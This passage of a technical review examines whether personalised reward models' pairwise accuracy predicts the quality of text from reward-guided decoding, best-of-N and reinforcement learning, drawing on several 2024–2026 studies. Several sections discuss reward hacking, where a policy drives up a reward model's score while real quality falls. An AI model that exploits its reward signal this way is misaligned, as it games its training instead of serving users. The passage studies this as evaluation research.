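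Dropping inconsistent people instead of inconsistent pairs has a similar problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking annotators against their own repeated labels, because it assumes a committed annotator will be highly consistent. But a careful person who finds two answers almost equally good would also fail this check. Filtering people out can also change the results. On PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

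Researchers can avoid these problems by keeping the slight preferences and reporting accuracy and repeat agreement separately for slight and strong ones. A score of 59% on slight preferences might be close to the ceiling for that group, while 73% on strong preferences might be well below theirs.

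## Why ranking two given responses well need not produce good new ones

A reward model can predict a user's choices as accurately as her consistency allows and still lead to text she dislikes. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two finished responses gets the higher score. The text she receives also depends on how far apart the scores are, how the reward model scores responses nobody has judged, and what the policy can write. Reward-guided decoding also requires scores for unfinished responses.

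### Accuracy ignores the size of the scores

Suppose someone replaces every score r with

r′(x, y, u) = a · r(x, y, u) + c(x, u), where a > 0

The accuracy stays the same, even if the constant c differs for every prompt and user.

The constant matters only when a system compares scores across prompts. In an example from *PerSPL*, the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another, so the pairwise accuracy is 100%. But if each chosen response is compared with both rejected ones, only three of the four comparisons are correct, because the second prompt's chosen response scores 1 and the first prompt's rejected response scores 100.

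Text generation compares responses to the same prompt, so c normally cancels out. In reward-guided decoding, c adds the same amount, λ · c, to the score of every candidate token, so the policy writes exactly the same text as with c = 0. But c does not cancel in policy accuracy, for which Rezk and colleagues sum the decoding score over all the tokens in a response. With λ = 1 and c = 1, a 100-token response gains 50 points more than a 50-token response.

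The factor a does change the text. Reward-guided decoding adds λ · r to a log probability, which has a fixed scale, so halving all the scores has the same effect as halving λ. In the earlier example, halving the scores replaced "clearly" with "perhaps". Researchers can adjust λ to compensate, but the right value may differ between users. In a Bradley–Terry model, a user who picks the short answer 95% of the time has a score difference of about 3, and one who picks it 73% of the time has a difference of about 1. With the same λ, the reward steers the text about three times as strongly for the first user, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether this suits both users.

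Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting policy is just as sensitive to scale. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give the policy that such training aims for as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, β sets the strength of the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by Z cancels the constant c, but doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling β. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so neither a nor c affects it.

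#### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also rank every response correctly but give nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Reinforcement learning then has little to work with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance,

Var(r) = ½ · mean of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two responses drawn from the policy. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3). Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

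In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its choices, using different mixtures of responses from the policy (Pythia-2.8B) and from other language models. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all six on a common scale before measuring the variance, because multiplying the scores by a constant *a* multiplies their variance by *a*².

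| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, its improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

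This proves that accuracy is not sufficient, but the negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial sixth model. The other five rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the experiment can't separate the two effects among ordinarily trained models. High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the responses' ArmoRM scores did not rise correspondingly.

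### Test pairs come from other models

Accuracy is averaged over a set of response pairs, which usually come from models other than the policy. In the table above, the trained reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' responses (76.2%) has the lowest accuracy on the policy's own (58.7%). An evaluator who saw only the accuracy on other models' responses would pick it. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

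Personalised datasets have the same problem. PRISM, for example, contains short answers from models from around 2023, so a policy that writes a page with headings and a table produces responses unlike any in the test pairs.

Testing on the policy's own responses seems the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data with a different share of the labels reversed. They let each in turn serve as the true standard and judged the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy had achieved:

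(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average score by the true standard, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised with the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy optimised with the true standard.

For best-of-N, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure when the test pairs came from RewardBench, whose responses come from many models, and 0.64 when the policy's own model wrote the responses. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.65, a difference about as large as the margin of error.

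For best-of-N, the type of prompt used to measure accuracy could matter a great deal. Improvement on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. For PPO, measuring accuracy on the same type of prompt as the task did not reliably strengthen the correlation, perhaps because training on one type also affects the others.

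### Best-of-N searches for the highest score

Suppose a user dislikes emoji and would rank any response with emoji below any response without. A reward model has learned her preferences perfectly except that it scores responses with emoji above all others. The policy uses emoji in 5% of its responses. In a random pair, the reward model is wrong only when exactly one response has emoji, which happens with probability

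2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.095

Its accuracy is therefore 90.5%. But best-of-N picks a response with emoji whenever at least one of the N candidates has any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N.

| Number of candidates | Chance that the user gets emoji |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

With 16 candidates, the user gets one of the policy's worst responses more often than not. On average, she would rank the selected response above only 43% of what the policy writes, so a random pick would be better for her. For a user with ten independent test pairs, the test has a 37% chance of missing this fault.

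Now take a less accurate reward model whose errors are scattered. Its score is the user's true preference plus random noise, both normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the true preference,

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

When the noise varies as much as the preference does, ρ is 0.71 and the accuracy is 75%. Best-of-N still brings 71% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would, whatever the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, the user would rank the selected response above more than 80% of what the policy writes, and she would get one from the worst 5% less than once in a thousand times. With only two, the two reward models perform almost equally, each selecting a response that beats about 62% of the policy's output, but with 16 the more accurate one, which leads by 15 points, does much worse.

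Real errors are probably a mixture of the two kinds. Wen and colleagues calculated how accuracy would relate to lost quality if all errors were scattered noise, and several of their reward models were far from that prediction. When they used one model as the true standard, quality hardly fell as the number of candidates grew. When they used another, quality eventually fell for nearly all the reward models, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

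#### How far to search

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this kind of decline systematically, with a fixed reward model in place of human judgement. Its quality score first rose roughly with √K and then fell, where K measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For best-of-N,

K = log N − (N − 1) / N

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. That paper did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result.

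Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that the average improvement is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With little data, the logarithm is the smaller term, and a longer search can't raise the limit.

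They tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on M comparisons labelled by the large one, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used them to pick from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. On either curve, quality improves slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

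The theory assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another. Under that assumption, a user's ten recorded choices would seem far too few for a long search. But a personalised model that has correctly learned that the user likes short answers can apply this to responses it has never seen, so the formula does not directly limit it. A model that has learned the wrong rule will apply it just as widely.

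### Reward-guided decoding needs scores for unfinished text

Test pairs contain complete responses, but reward-guided decoding scores a response after every token. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give unfinished ones any score, because training compares only the final scores. In an extreme case, the model could give every unfinished response a score of 0 and still have 100% accuracy on the test pairs. Its scores would then guide only the choice of the last token.

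A preference for short answers is hard to apply token by token, even with sensible scores. After ten tokens, an answer that will end up short is the same length as one that will end up long. The reward model has to give higher scores to openings that tend to lead to short answers, or to stopping when the policy could stop. Ranking a finished short answer above a finished long one tests neither ability.

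Rashid and colleagues instead train on the beginnings of responses. They cut both responses in a pair after the same number of tokens, for every possible number, and keep the original label. With enough data, the difference between two openings' scores then gives the probability that a response that starts with one will be preferred to a response that starts with the other. On three text-generation datasets, this worked better than two earlier decoding methods and about as well as fine-tuning the policy. These tests used no information about individual users.

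*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes giving each unfinished response the score of its best possible completion. This can produce a different ranking from the method of Rashid and colleagues. Suppose one opening leads to a short answer scoring 2 in 20% of cases and to a rambling one scoring −1 in the other 80%, while a second opening always leads to an answer scoring 0.5. A response with the first opening would be preferred only 31% of the time, so their method ranks the second opening higher. Scoring by the best completion ranks the first higher, with 2 against 0.5. The first opening is the better choice only if decoding can then steer the policy away from the rambling answer.

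### The policy may never write what the user wants

In a test pair, the response the user chose may come from a much better model than the policy, or one with a very different style. Recognising it is no use if the policy can't write anything like it. If a share q of the policy's responses suit the user, the chance that at least one of N candidates does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 15% for 16 candidates and 47% for 64. If the policy never produces a good response, even a perfect reward model can only pick the least bad one. Frick and colleagues account for this in their benchmark, which includes sets of 32 responses to questions with checkable answers. They removed every question on which a language model's answers were all wrong or all right, since no reward model could then make a better choice.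 Reward-guided decoding has a similar limit at each step, because it considers only the policy's most probable tokens.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare response more common, but it may get stuck on a mediocre one first. In the simplest version of the theory of Shang and colleagues, training pushes the policy towards each response y with a force of

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability and V is the average reward. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response (reward 1) 2% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 50% of the time and a poor one (0) 48% of the time. The average reward is 0.27. The push is 0.015 towards the excellent response and 0.115 towards the mediocre one, almost eight times as strong.

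An error can help here. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average reward falls to 0.02. The push towards the excellent response rises to about 0.020, and the mediocre response now becomes less likely. The error lowers pairwise accuracy, since the model no longer scores the mediocre response above the poor one, but the policy improves faster. Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on responses the policy hardly ever writes have a negligible effect on this kind of training. But best-of-N can still select a rare response that the reward model overrates, as the emoji example shows.

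Across three families of language models, versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error would be usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were sometimes still weak.

### How well accuracy predicts results in practice

Even so, more accurate reward models tend to produce better text. The table shows the correlation between accuracy and results in four studies of shared reward models. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

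| Study | Method | Reward models | Measure of the results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | 113 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 10 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | Direct preference optimization | 9 | Human votes | 0.77 |
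| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 6 | Another reward model | −0.51 |

The correlations aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how much the reward models differ. The only negative one comes from the experiment with the artificial, perfectly accurate model, and it uses accuracy on other models' responses.

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N most reliably. This fits the theory, since best-of-N only needs the reward model to put responses in the right order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The rank correlations in Wen and colleagues' experiment imply that the more accurate of two reward models also gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO. Their reward models differed mainly in how many randomly reversed labels they had learned from. That should produce mostly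 scattered errors, the kind that accuracy measures well.

The high correlation in *RewardBench 2* also comes from favourable conditions. Malik and colleagues included reward models with a wide range of scores, and most of the seven benchmarks test skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge, where one answer is right for everyone. Their accuracy measure is stricter than pairwise accuracy. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

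The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to roughly 60, so a gap of almost 19 points in accuracy made little difference. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which were built on a different version of Llama from the policy or had learned from different prompts, did much worse. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results with reinforcement learning.

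Frick and colleagues' study is the only one in the table in which people judged new text. Each of nine reward models scored 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used these scores to pair responses, then trained a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies' answers.

Accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena choices predicted the outcome better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall was almost uncorrelated with the outcome, and scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with it. Giving more weight to the categories in which each reward model was weakest raised accuracy's correlation with the outcome from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that training exploits whatever weakness a reward model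 has, and an average can hide such a weakness, as the 90.5% figure hid the problem with emoji.

The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, though, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the highest correlation among the many measures tested, so it is probably too high. Voters would prefer the most successful copy to the untrained model only about 55% of the time, and four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model, within the margin of error.

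These experiments support using accuracy to rule out poor reward models, especially for best-of-N. They give much less reason to trust a small lead in accuracy, such as PReF's over PAL on the full set of PRISM test pairs. Their votes and benchmarks also measured what suits people in general rather than any individual user.

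## Experiments with reward-guided decoding: accuracy against the text produced

In a paper that first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in January 2026, Rezk and colleagues tested personalised reward models with reward-guided decoding. They conclude that accuracy "fails catastrophically" as a way to choose a reward model for such decoding.

They argue that a reward model that ranks finished responses well may rank them badly once a system applies its scores token by token and adds them to the policy's log probabilities. Even if the combined score ranks responses well, they argue, text generated with it may not resemble what the user would write.

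### How the experiments worked

Reward-guided decoding picks each token by its log probability under the policy plus λ times its reward. Measuring policy accuracy involves no new text. Researchers take the two recorded responses in a held-out pair and add up this score over all the tokens of each:

s(x, y, u) = Σ [log P(token | x, text before it) + λ · r(x, text up to and including it, u)]

The pair counts as a hit if the chosen response has the higher total. Only the policy's probabilities matter when λ = 0. When λ is very large, the result depends only on the reward model's scores for unfinished text, so replacing the policy doesn't change it.

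Reward models differ in the size of their scores, so Rezk and colleagues tuned λ for each one. On Reddit TL;DR and PRISM, they chose the value that gave the highest policy accuracy on held-out choices by the training users. On their own dataset, Pref-LaMP, they maximised a combination of policy accuracy, similarity to the user's real text, and the probability the policy assigned to the generated text.

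The experiments tested LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and P-DPO, the version of P-RLHF that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. LoRe-Alt is LoRe trained by alternating updates to the users' weights and the shared components. MPU and MPU-Avg are simple baselines that give each user a separate small network. The experiments also included three shared reward models. The ordinary one scores a response from its last token, another averages a score over every token, and GenARM scores each next token directly. PAL cannot guide decoding and P-DPO has no separate reward model, so both are missing from some of the results.

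| Dataset | Training users (pairs each) | New users (pairs each) | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) | SmolLM2: 135M, 360M, 1.7B |
| PRISM | 1,232 (22) | 139 (15) | Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 (49) | 126 (49) | Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B |

The reward models use the smallest language model in each family. Even the largest policy, with 7 billion parameters, is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

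### From reward accuracy to policy accuracy

The table shows the TL;DR results for the smallest and largest policies.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Shared | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
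| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Shared, token average | 38.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
| Policy alone | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe does well on both measures. Its policy accuracy is the same for every policy, so the reward model's scores must determine the result for almost every pair, and they evidently work on unfinished summaries too. Every other method scored below the policy alone at all three sizes. Length may explain part of that shortfall, because Rezk and colleagues score the policy alone by its average log probability per token but use a total for the guided score, so longer responses get lower guided scores. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores can also change its policy accuracy without changing the text it produces, so a low policy accuracy does not prove that a reward model guides decoding badly.

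The paper compares the two rankings of methods using Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On TL;DR, it was 0.31 for the smallest policy, 0.08 for the middle one and 0.09 for the largest.

These figures come from eight methods, so tau has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. They also change considerably when one or two methods are left out. The averages in the table give a tau of −0.14 for the largest policy, which becomes −0.52 without LoRe and +0.20 without GenARM and the token-average model. The published value is 0.09, probably because each training run was counted as a separate method. The results show that a method with high reward accuracy can have low policy accuracy, as MPU does, but they are weak evidence of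 how closely the two are related in general.

The ranking of methods by reward accuracy also differs between studies. PAL has the highest accuracy here, at 87.0%. In *PerSPL* it scored 56% to 58% on TL;DR, about level with VPL at the bottom, while LoRe scored 65% to 68%. The two studies used different language models and different selections of the data.

On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29. Rezk and colleagues emphasise that VPL had the highest policy accuracy, 63.8% to 66.4%, even though its reward accuracy was 9.5 points lower than the shared model's. They call this a "complete ranking inversion", but each policy accuracy is based on one pair from each of 139 users, so its margin of error is about 8 points. VPL's largest lead over the shared model is 1.9 points, or fewer than three pairs, and the shared model is slightly ahead with the 3B and 7B policies.

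Random error of this size weakens any correlation, and averaging over the runs removes some of the error. With the 7B policy, the averages give a tau of 0.43, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to quite a strong one.

On PRISM, the shared model ranked 77.9% of the finished responses correctly, but its policy accuracy was 64.5% with each of the four policies. Since the choice of policy made no difference, the 13-point drop must come from the reward model's scores for unfinished text, which its training never constrained.

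### Pref-LaMP: generated titles against the user's own

Neither measure so far tests generated text. To test generation, Rezk and colleagues needed prompts for which they knew what the user would have written. *LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, had introduced a benchmark of seven personalised tasks, one of which is to write a research paper's title from its abstract. The user is a researcher, and the real title is the reference text. Pref-LaMP adds a rejected title to each real one, so the same data can also be used to measure pairwise accuracy.

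Rezk and colleagues took the rejected title from another researcher's paper, chosen at random from those whose abstracts were closest in meaning to the user's. They had first tried titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could tell these from human writing, so a reward model could have scored well just by recognising machine-written text.

They measured the generated titles mainly with ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share. ROUGE-1 looks at single words and in its usual form is

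ROUGE-1 = 2 · shared words / (words in generated text + words in reference)

Suppose a user called her paper "Learning Personal Preferences from Few Choices" and the policy suggests "Learning Preferences from Few Comparisons with Language Models". The titles have six and eight words and share four. The ROUGE-1 score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total, which is 8/14, or 57 out of 100. ROUGE-L counts only shared words that appear in the same order, which gives the same score here. "Ten Answers Reveal What You Like" would score 0 on both measures, although the user might like it better. The paper also reports BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to compare meaning.

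| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 7B | ROUGE-1, 3B | ROUGE-1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 85.0% | 69.1% | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe-Alt | 85.0% | 66.5% | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Shared, token average | 84.7% | 78.4% | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 64.0% | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| MPU | 65.3% | 64.8% | 44.8 | 45.6 |
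| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| No guidance | – | – | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The ordinary shared model and LoRe differ by 19 points in accuracy but produce titles with the same ROUGE-1. PReF matches their ROUGE-1, although its reward model is barely better than chance. For the four policies, tau between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 across methods was between −0.11 and −0.15, and policy accuracy correlated no better with ROUGE-1. Rezk and colleagues call this a "complete decoupling" of ranking from generation.

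With the two larger policies, in-context learning did better than guidance from any reward model. Given five of the user's earlier abstracts and titles, retrieved for their similarity to the new abstract, the 7B policy scored about 49, which was 2.9 points above the best guided method. If the generated title and the user's own title each have ten words, one more shared word adds 10 points, so this lead amounts to about one extra shared word in every three or four titles. With the two smaller policies, the best guided methods scored about 1.5 points higher than in-context learning.

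### Did the guidance change the text?

If λ was very small, every reward model would have led to nearly the same titles, whatever its accuracy. The scores suggest that this happened, since the ordinary shared model, LoRe and MPU-Avg score within 0.05 ROUGE-1 points of each other with every policy and also match on ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

Three other methods seem to match them too. The published figures are averages, apparently over three runs, with a standard deviation. If two runs scored the same and the third did worse, the score of the two good runs was

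average + standard deviation / √3

LoRe-Alt averaged 35.1 with the 0.5B policy, with a standard deviation of 10.8. These figures imply a score of 41.4 for the two good runs, the same as LoRe's. For the larger policies, the formula gives 45.5, 45.2 and 45.9, while LoRe scored 45.5, 45.1 and 46.0. It also puts MPU and PReF within 0.1 points of LoRe at every size. Six reward models with accuracies from 51% to 85% are unlikely to have improved the titles by the same amount. More likely, their guidance was usually too weak to make a difference.

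Policy accuracy suggests the same. On Pref-LaMP it rises with the size of the policy, from 67.8% to 71.0% for LoRe and from 66.1% to 70.0% for PReF. The reward models stayed the same, so the policy's probabilities must account for the increase. If the reward scores had dominated, a larger policy would have made no difference, as happened with LoRe on TL;DR.

The tuning could explain why the guidance was so weak. Rezk and colleagues chose λ by combining three quantities, two of which were similarity to the real title and the text's probability under the policy. Both tend to fall when a poor reward model pulls the text away from what the policy would write. A poor reward model would therefore have received a small λ, which limited its effect on the titles. This is sensible practice, but it makes comparing the finished titles a weak test of the reward models.

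Leaving out the third runs of LoRe-Alt, MPU and PReF, titles guided by any of the six methods scored higher than unguided titles, by roughly 1.1, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.5 points from the smallest policy to the largest. A gain that is the same for good and bad reward models probably comes from something the guided runs had in common, such as when generation stopped. Running the same decoding code with λ = 0 would show how much of the gain is unrelated to reward.

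Correlations are bound to be weak under these conditions, because if six of the nine methods differ in ROUGE-1 only by chance, no measure could predict the order of those six.

Reward guidance may also have little effect on texts as short as titles. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* had the same 7B policy write titles for abstracts from the same benchmark, with three of the user's earlier papers in the prompt. A small ranking model, trained to predict ROUGE-L, steered the policy whenever the policy was uncertain about the next token, which was seldom in such short texts. Making the steering ten times stronger left ROUGE-L unchanged at 38.19. Yet the titles the ranking model picked from 64 candidates averaged 39.6, so a reward model can select better titles without being able to guide the policy to them.

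### Topic, taste and the wording of a title

Pref-LaMP's pairs may test whether a title fits the abstract rather than what the user prefers. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a reader who knows nothing about the user can often tell which title is right. If the abstract describes a way to train robots to fold towels, a title about robots stacking boxes is wrong for every researcher. The shared model had no information about users, yet no personalised method exceeded its 85.0% accuracy.

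The 19-point gap between the shared model and LoRe therefore mostly reflects how well each matches titles to abstracts. A 7B policy that has read the abstract will rarely write a title for a different paper, so a reward model that can tell the right paper's title from another's adds nothing the policy cannot already do. This alone could explain why higher accuracy did not produce better titles. These pairs do not test whether a reward model that knew the user's taste would improve them.

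The users also never chose between the two titles. Rezk and colleagues infer the preference from authorship, but a paper often has several authors, and a journal or a supervisor may have influenced the title. The user might even prefer a generated title to her own.

ROUGE has a similar limit, since it treats the published title as the only good one. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ROUGE-L and BLEU, which also counts longer runs of shared words, gave the top score to the same title out of 64 candidates for only 31% of the abstracts. Both measure overlap with the same published title, so a measure of what the user likes could differ from them by much more.

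#### What the examples in the prompt add

These limits also apply to in-context learning. With the 7B policy, random examples raised ROUGE-1 by 2.0 points over no examples, and retrieved examples raised it by another 1.5. Examples of any kind show the policy what titles in this dataset look like. Retrieved examples also come from papers on related subjects, and researchers tend to reuse technical terms and the names of their own systems. Either effect could increase the number of shared words even if the policy hasn't learned the user's style.

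Giving the policy another researcher's titles on the same subject would separate the user's style from the topic. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports a related check on a different task, explaining to users why a product or place suits them. Each trained selection method picked from 64 explanations, once with the user's own fitted parameters or examples and once with another user's. The swap changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.08 points. The paper attributes this to the prompt, which already contained the user's profile when the policy wrote the candidates. The check didn't swap that profile, so it doesn't show how much of the profile's effect is specific to the user.

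In-context learning is still the strongest method on this task, and its advantage grew with the size of the policy. The paper did not test it together with reward guidance, which might still help a policy that already has the user's examples in its prompt.

### Equal accuracy, very different titles

One comparison on Pref-LaMP avoids most of these problems. The ordinary shared model and the token-average version have almost the same accuracy on the same pairs, 85.0% and 84.7%. Guidance with the token-average model clearly changed the titles and made them worse.

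| Policy | No guidance | Shared | Shared, token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 32.8 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.1 | 36.4 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 38.9 |

The gap in ROUGE-1 between the two shared models is 7 to 13 points, or about one shared word per ten-word title. BERTScore also fell 0.2 to 2.0 points below its level without guidance. A smaller λ might have prevented this damage, but reward accuracy does not predict it. Policy accuracy is misleading here, because the token-average model had the highest policy accuracy of all the reward models, 78% to 79%.

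#### When a reward model judges its own output

Researchers often check whether the reward model scores guided text higher than unguided text. Rezk and colleagues ran this check for every method that could guide decoding. The table shows how often each reward model scored its own guided title higher than the unguided one.

| Reward model | 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Shared | 99.9% | 99.9% |
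| Shared, token average | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| LoRe-Alt | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| LoRe | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| MPU-Avg | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| MPU | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| PReF | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| VPL | 51.1% | 48.4% |

With the 0.5B policy, the token-average model ranked its own titles higher 98.4% of the time, even though guidance cut their ROUGE-1 by 9 points. GenARM's win rate was close to 100% at every size, but its titles were slightly worse than unguided ones with three of the four policies. Guided decoding selects tokens that the reward model scores highly, so a high score from the same model is not evidence of quality.

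Rezk and colleagues interpret these figures as reward hacking. That fits the token-average model, but probably not the ordinary shared model, whose titles had the same ROUGE-1 as LoRe's. The shared model's 99.9% win rate may come from a small difference in nearly all guided titles, such as how they end, that happens to raise its scores. LoRe's 74% would then come from scoring almost the same titles. If so, the win rates mostly measure how consistently one trivial change affects each reward model's scores.

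### Altered methods and later results

Rezk and colleagues tested some methods in versions that differ from the originals, so the low scores may not apply to the originals. PReF normally starts from a table of many users' choices on the same pairs, but Pref-LaMP and the real PRISM choices have no such overlap. They also changed how PReF sets its initial weights so that it could score single responses. The original LoRe-Alt builds on a ready-made reward model and penalises straying too far from it, but they trained theirs from Qwen2.5-0.5B with neither the reward model nor the penalty. Their version of standard LoRe is better supported, because with the original's settings on PRISM it reached 55.59%, against 55.55% for the released code.

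The paper reports identical P-DPO results on Pref-LaMP for all four policies, including a ROUGE-1 of 40.65 and its standard deviation. Four separately trained models would not get exactly the same scores, so the paper apparently repeats one result, probably the one for the 0.5B policy, whose unguided titles scored 40.3. The figures therefore don't show that personalised fine-tuning falls behind as policies grow.

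There seems to be no direct replication of the Pref-LaMP experiment yet. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a personalised reward model that learns to generate a checklist for judging responses. The method improved both reward accuracy and personalised text. This result is compatible with those on Pref-LaMP, because one method can improve both measures even if accuracy poorly predicts which of several methods will write the best text.

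## Experiments with best-of-N and reinforcement learning: can a better test set predict quality?

A reward model can score well on Pref-LaMP just by matching titles to abstracts, so unsuitable test pairs may be one reason accuracy on it did not predict the quality of the generated titles. In April 2026, Ma and colleagues published Personalized RewardBench, a test set meant to isolate individual preferences. They conclude that accuracy on it predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO, and does so better than accuracy on Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench. The evidence comes from only six reward models.

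### One answer that meets the user's wishes and one that avoids them

The questions come from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people posted along with a longer account of what they wanted to know. Each question has a rubric listing about five points that the person who asked it wanted the answer to cover. Ma and colleagues used 2,830 questions, one per user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

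Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, each up to 100 words long and with ten of the user's earlier posts in the prompt. It was instructed to cover the rubric's points in the "chosen" answer and avoid them in the "rejected" one. The users never compared the two answers, so their preference is inferred from the rubric.

Five people then divided the answers among themselves and rated them from 1 to 5. When a rater found an answer unsatisfactory, the researchers generated a new one using the rater's comments. This happened in 156 pairs, and 26 needed another round. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, then of the rejected ones.

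| Subject | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Fit to the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
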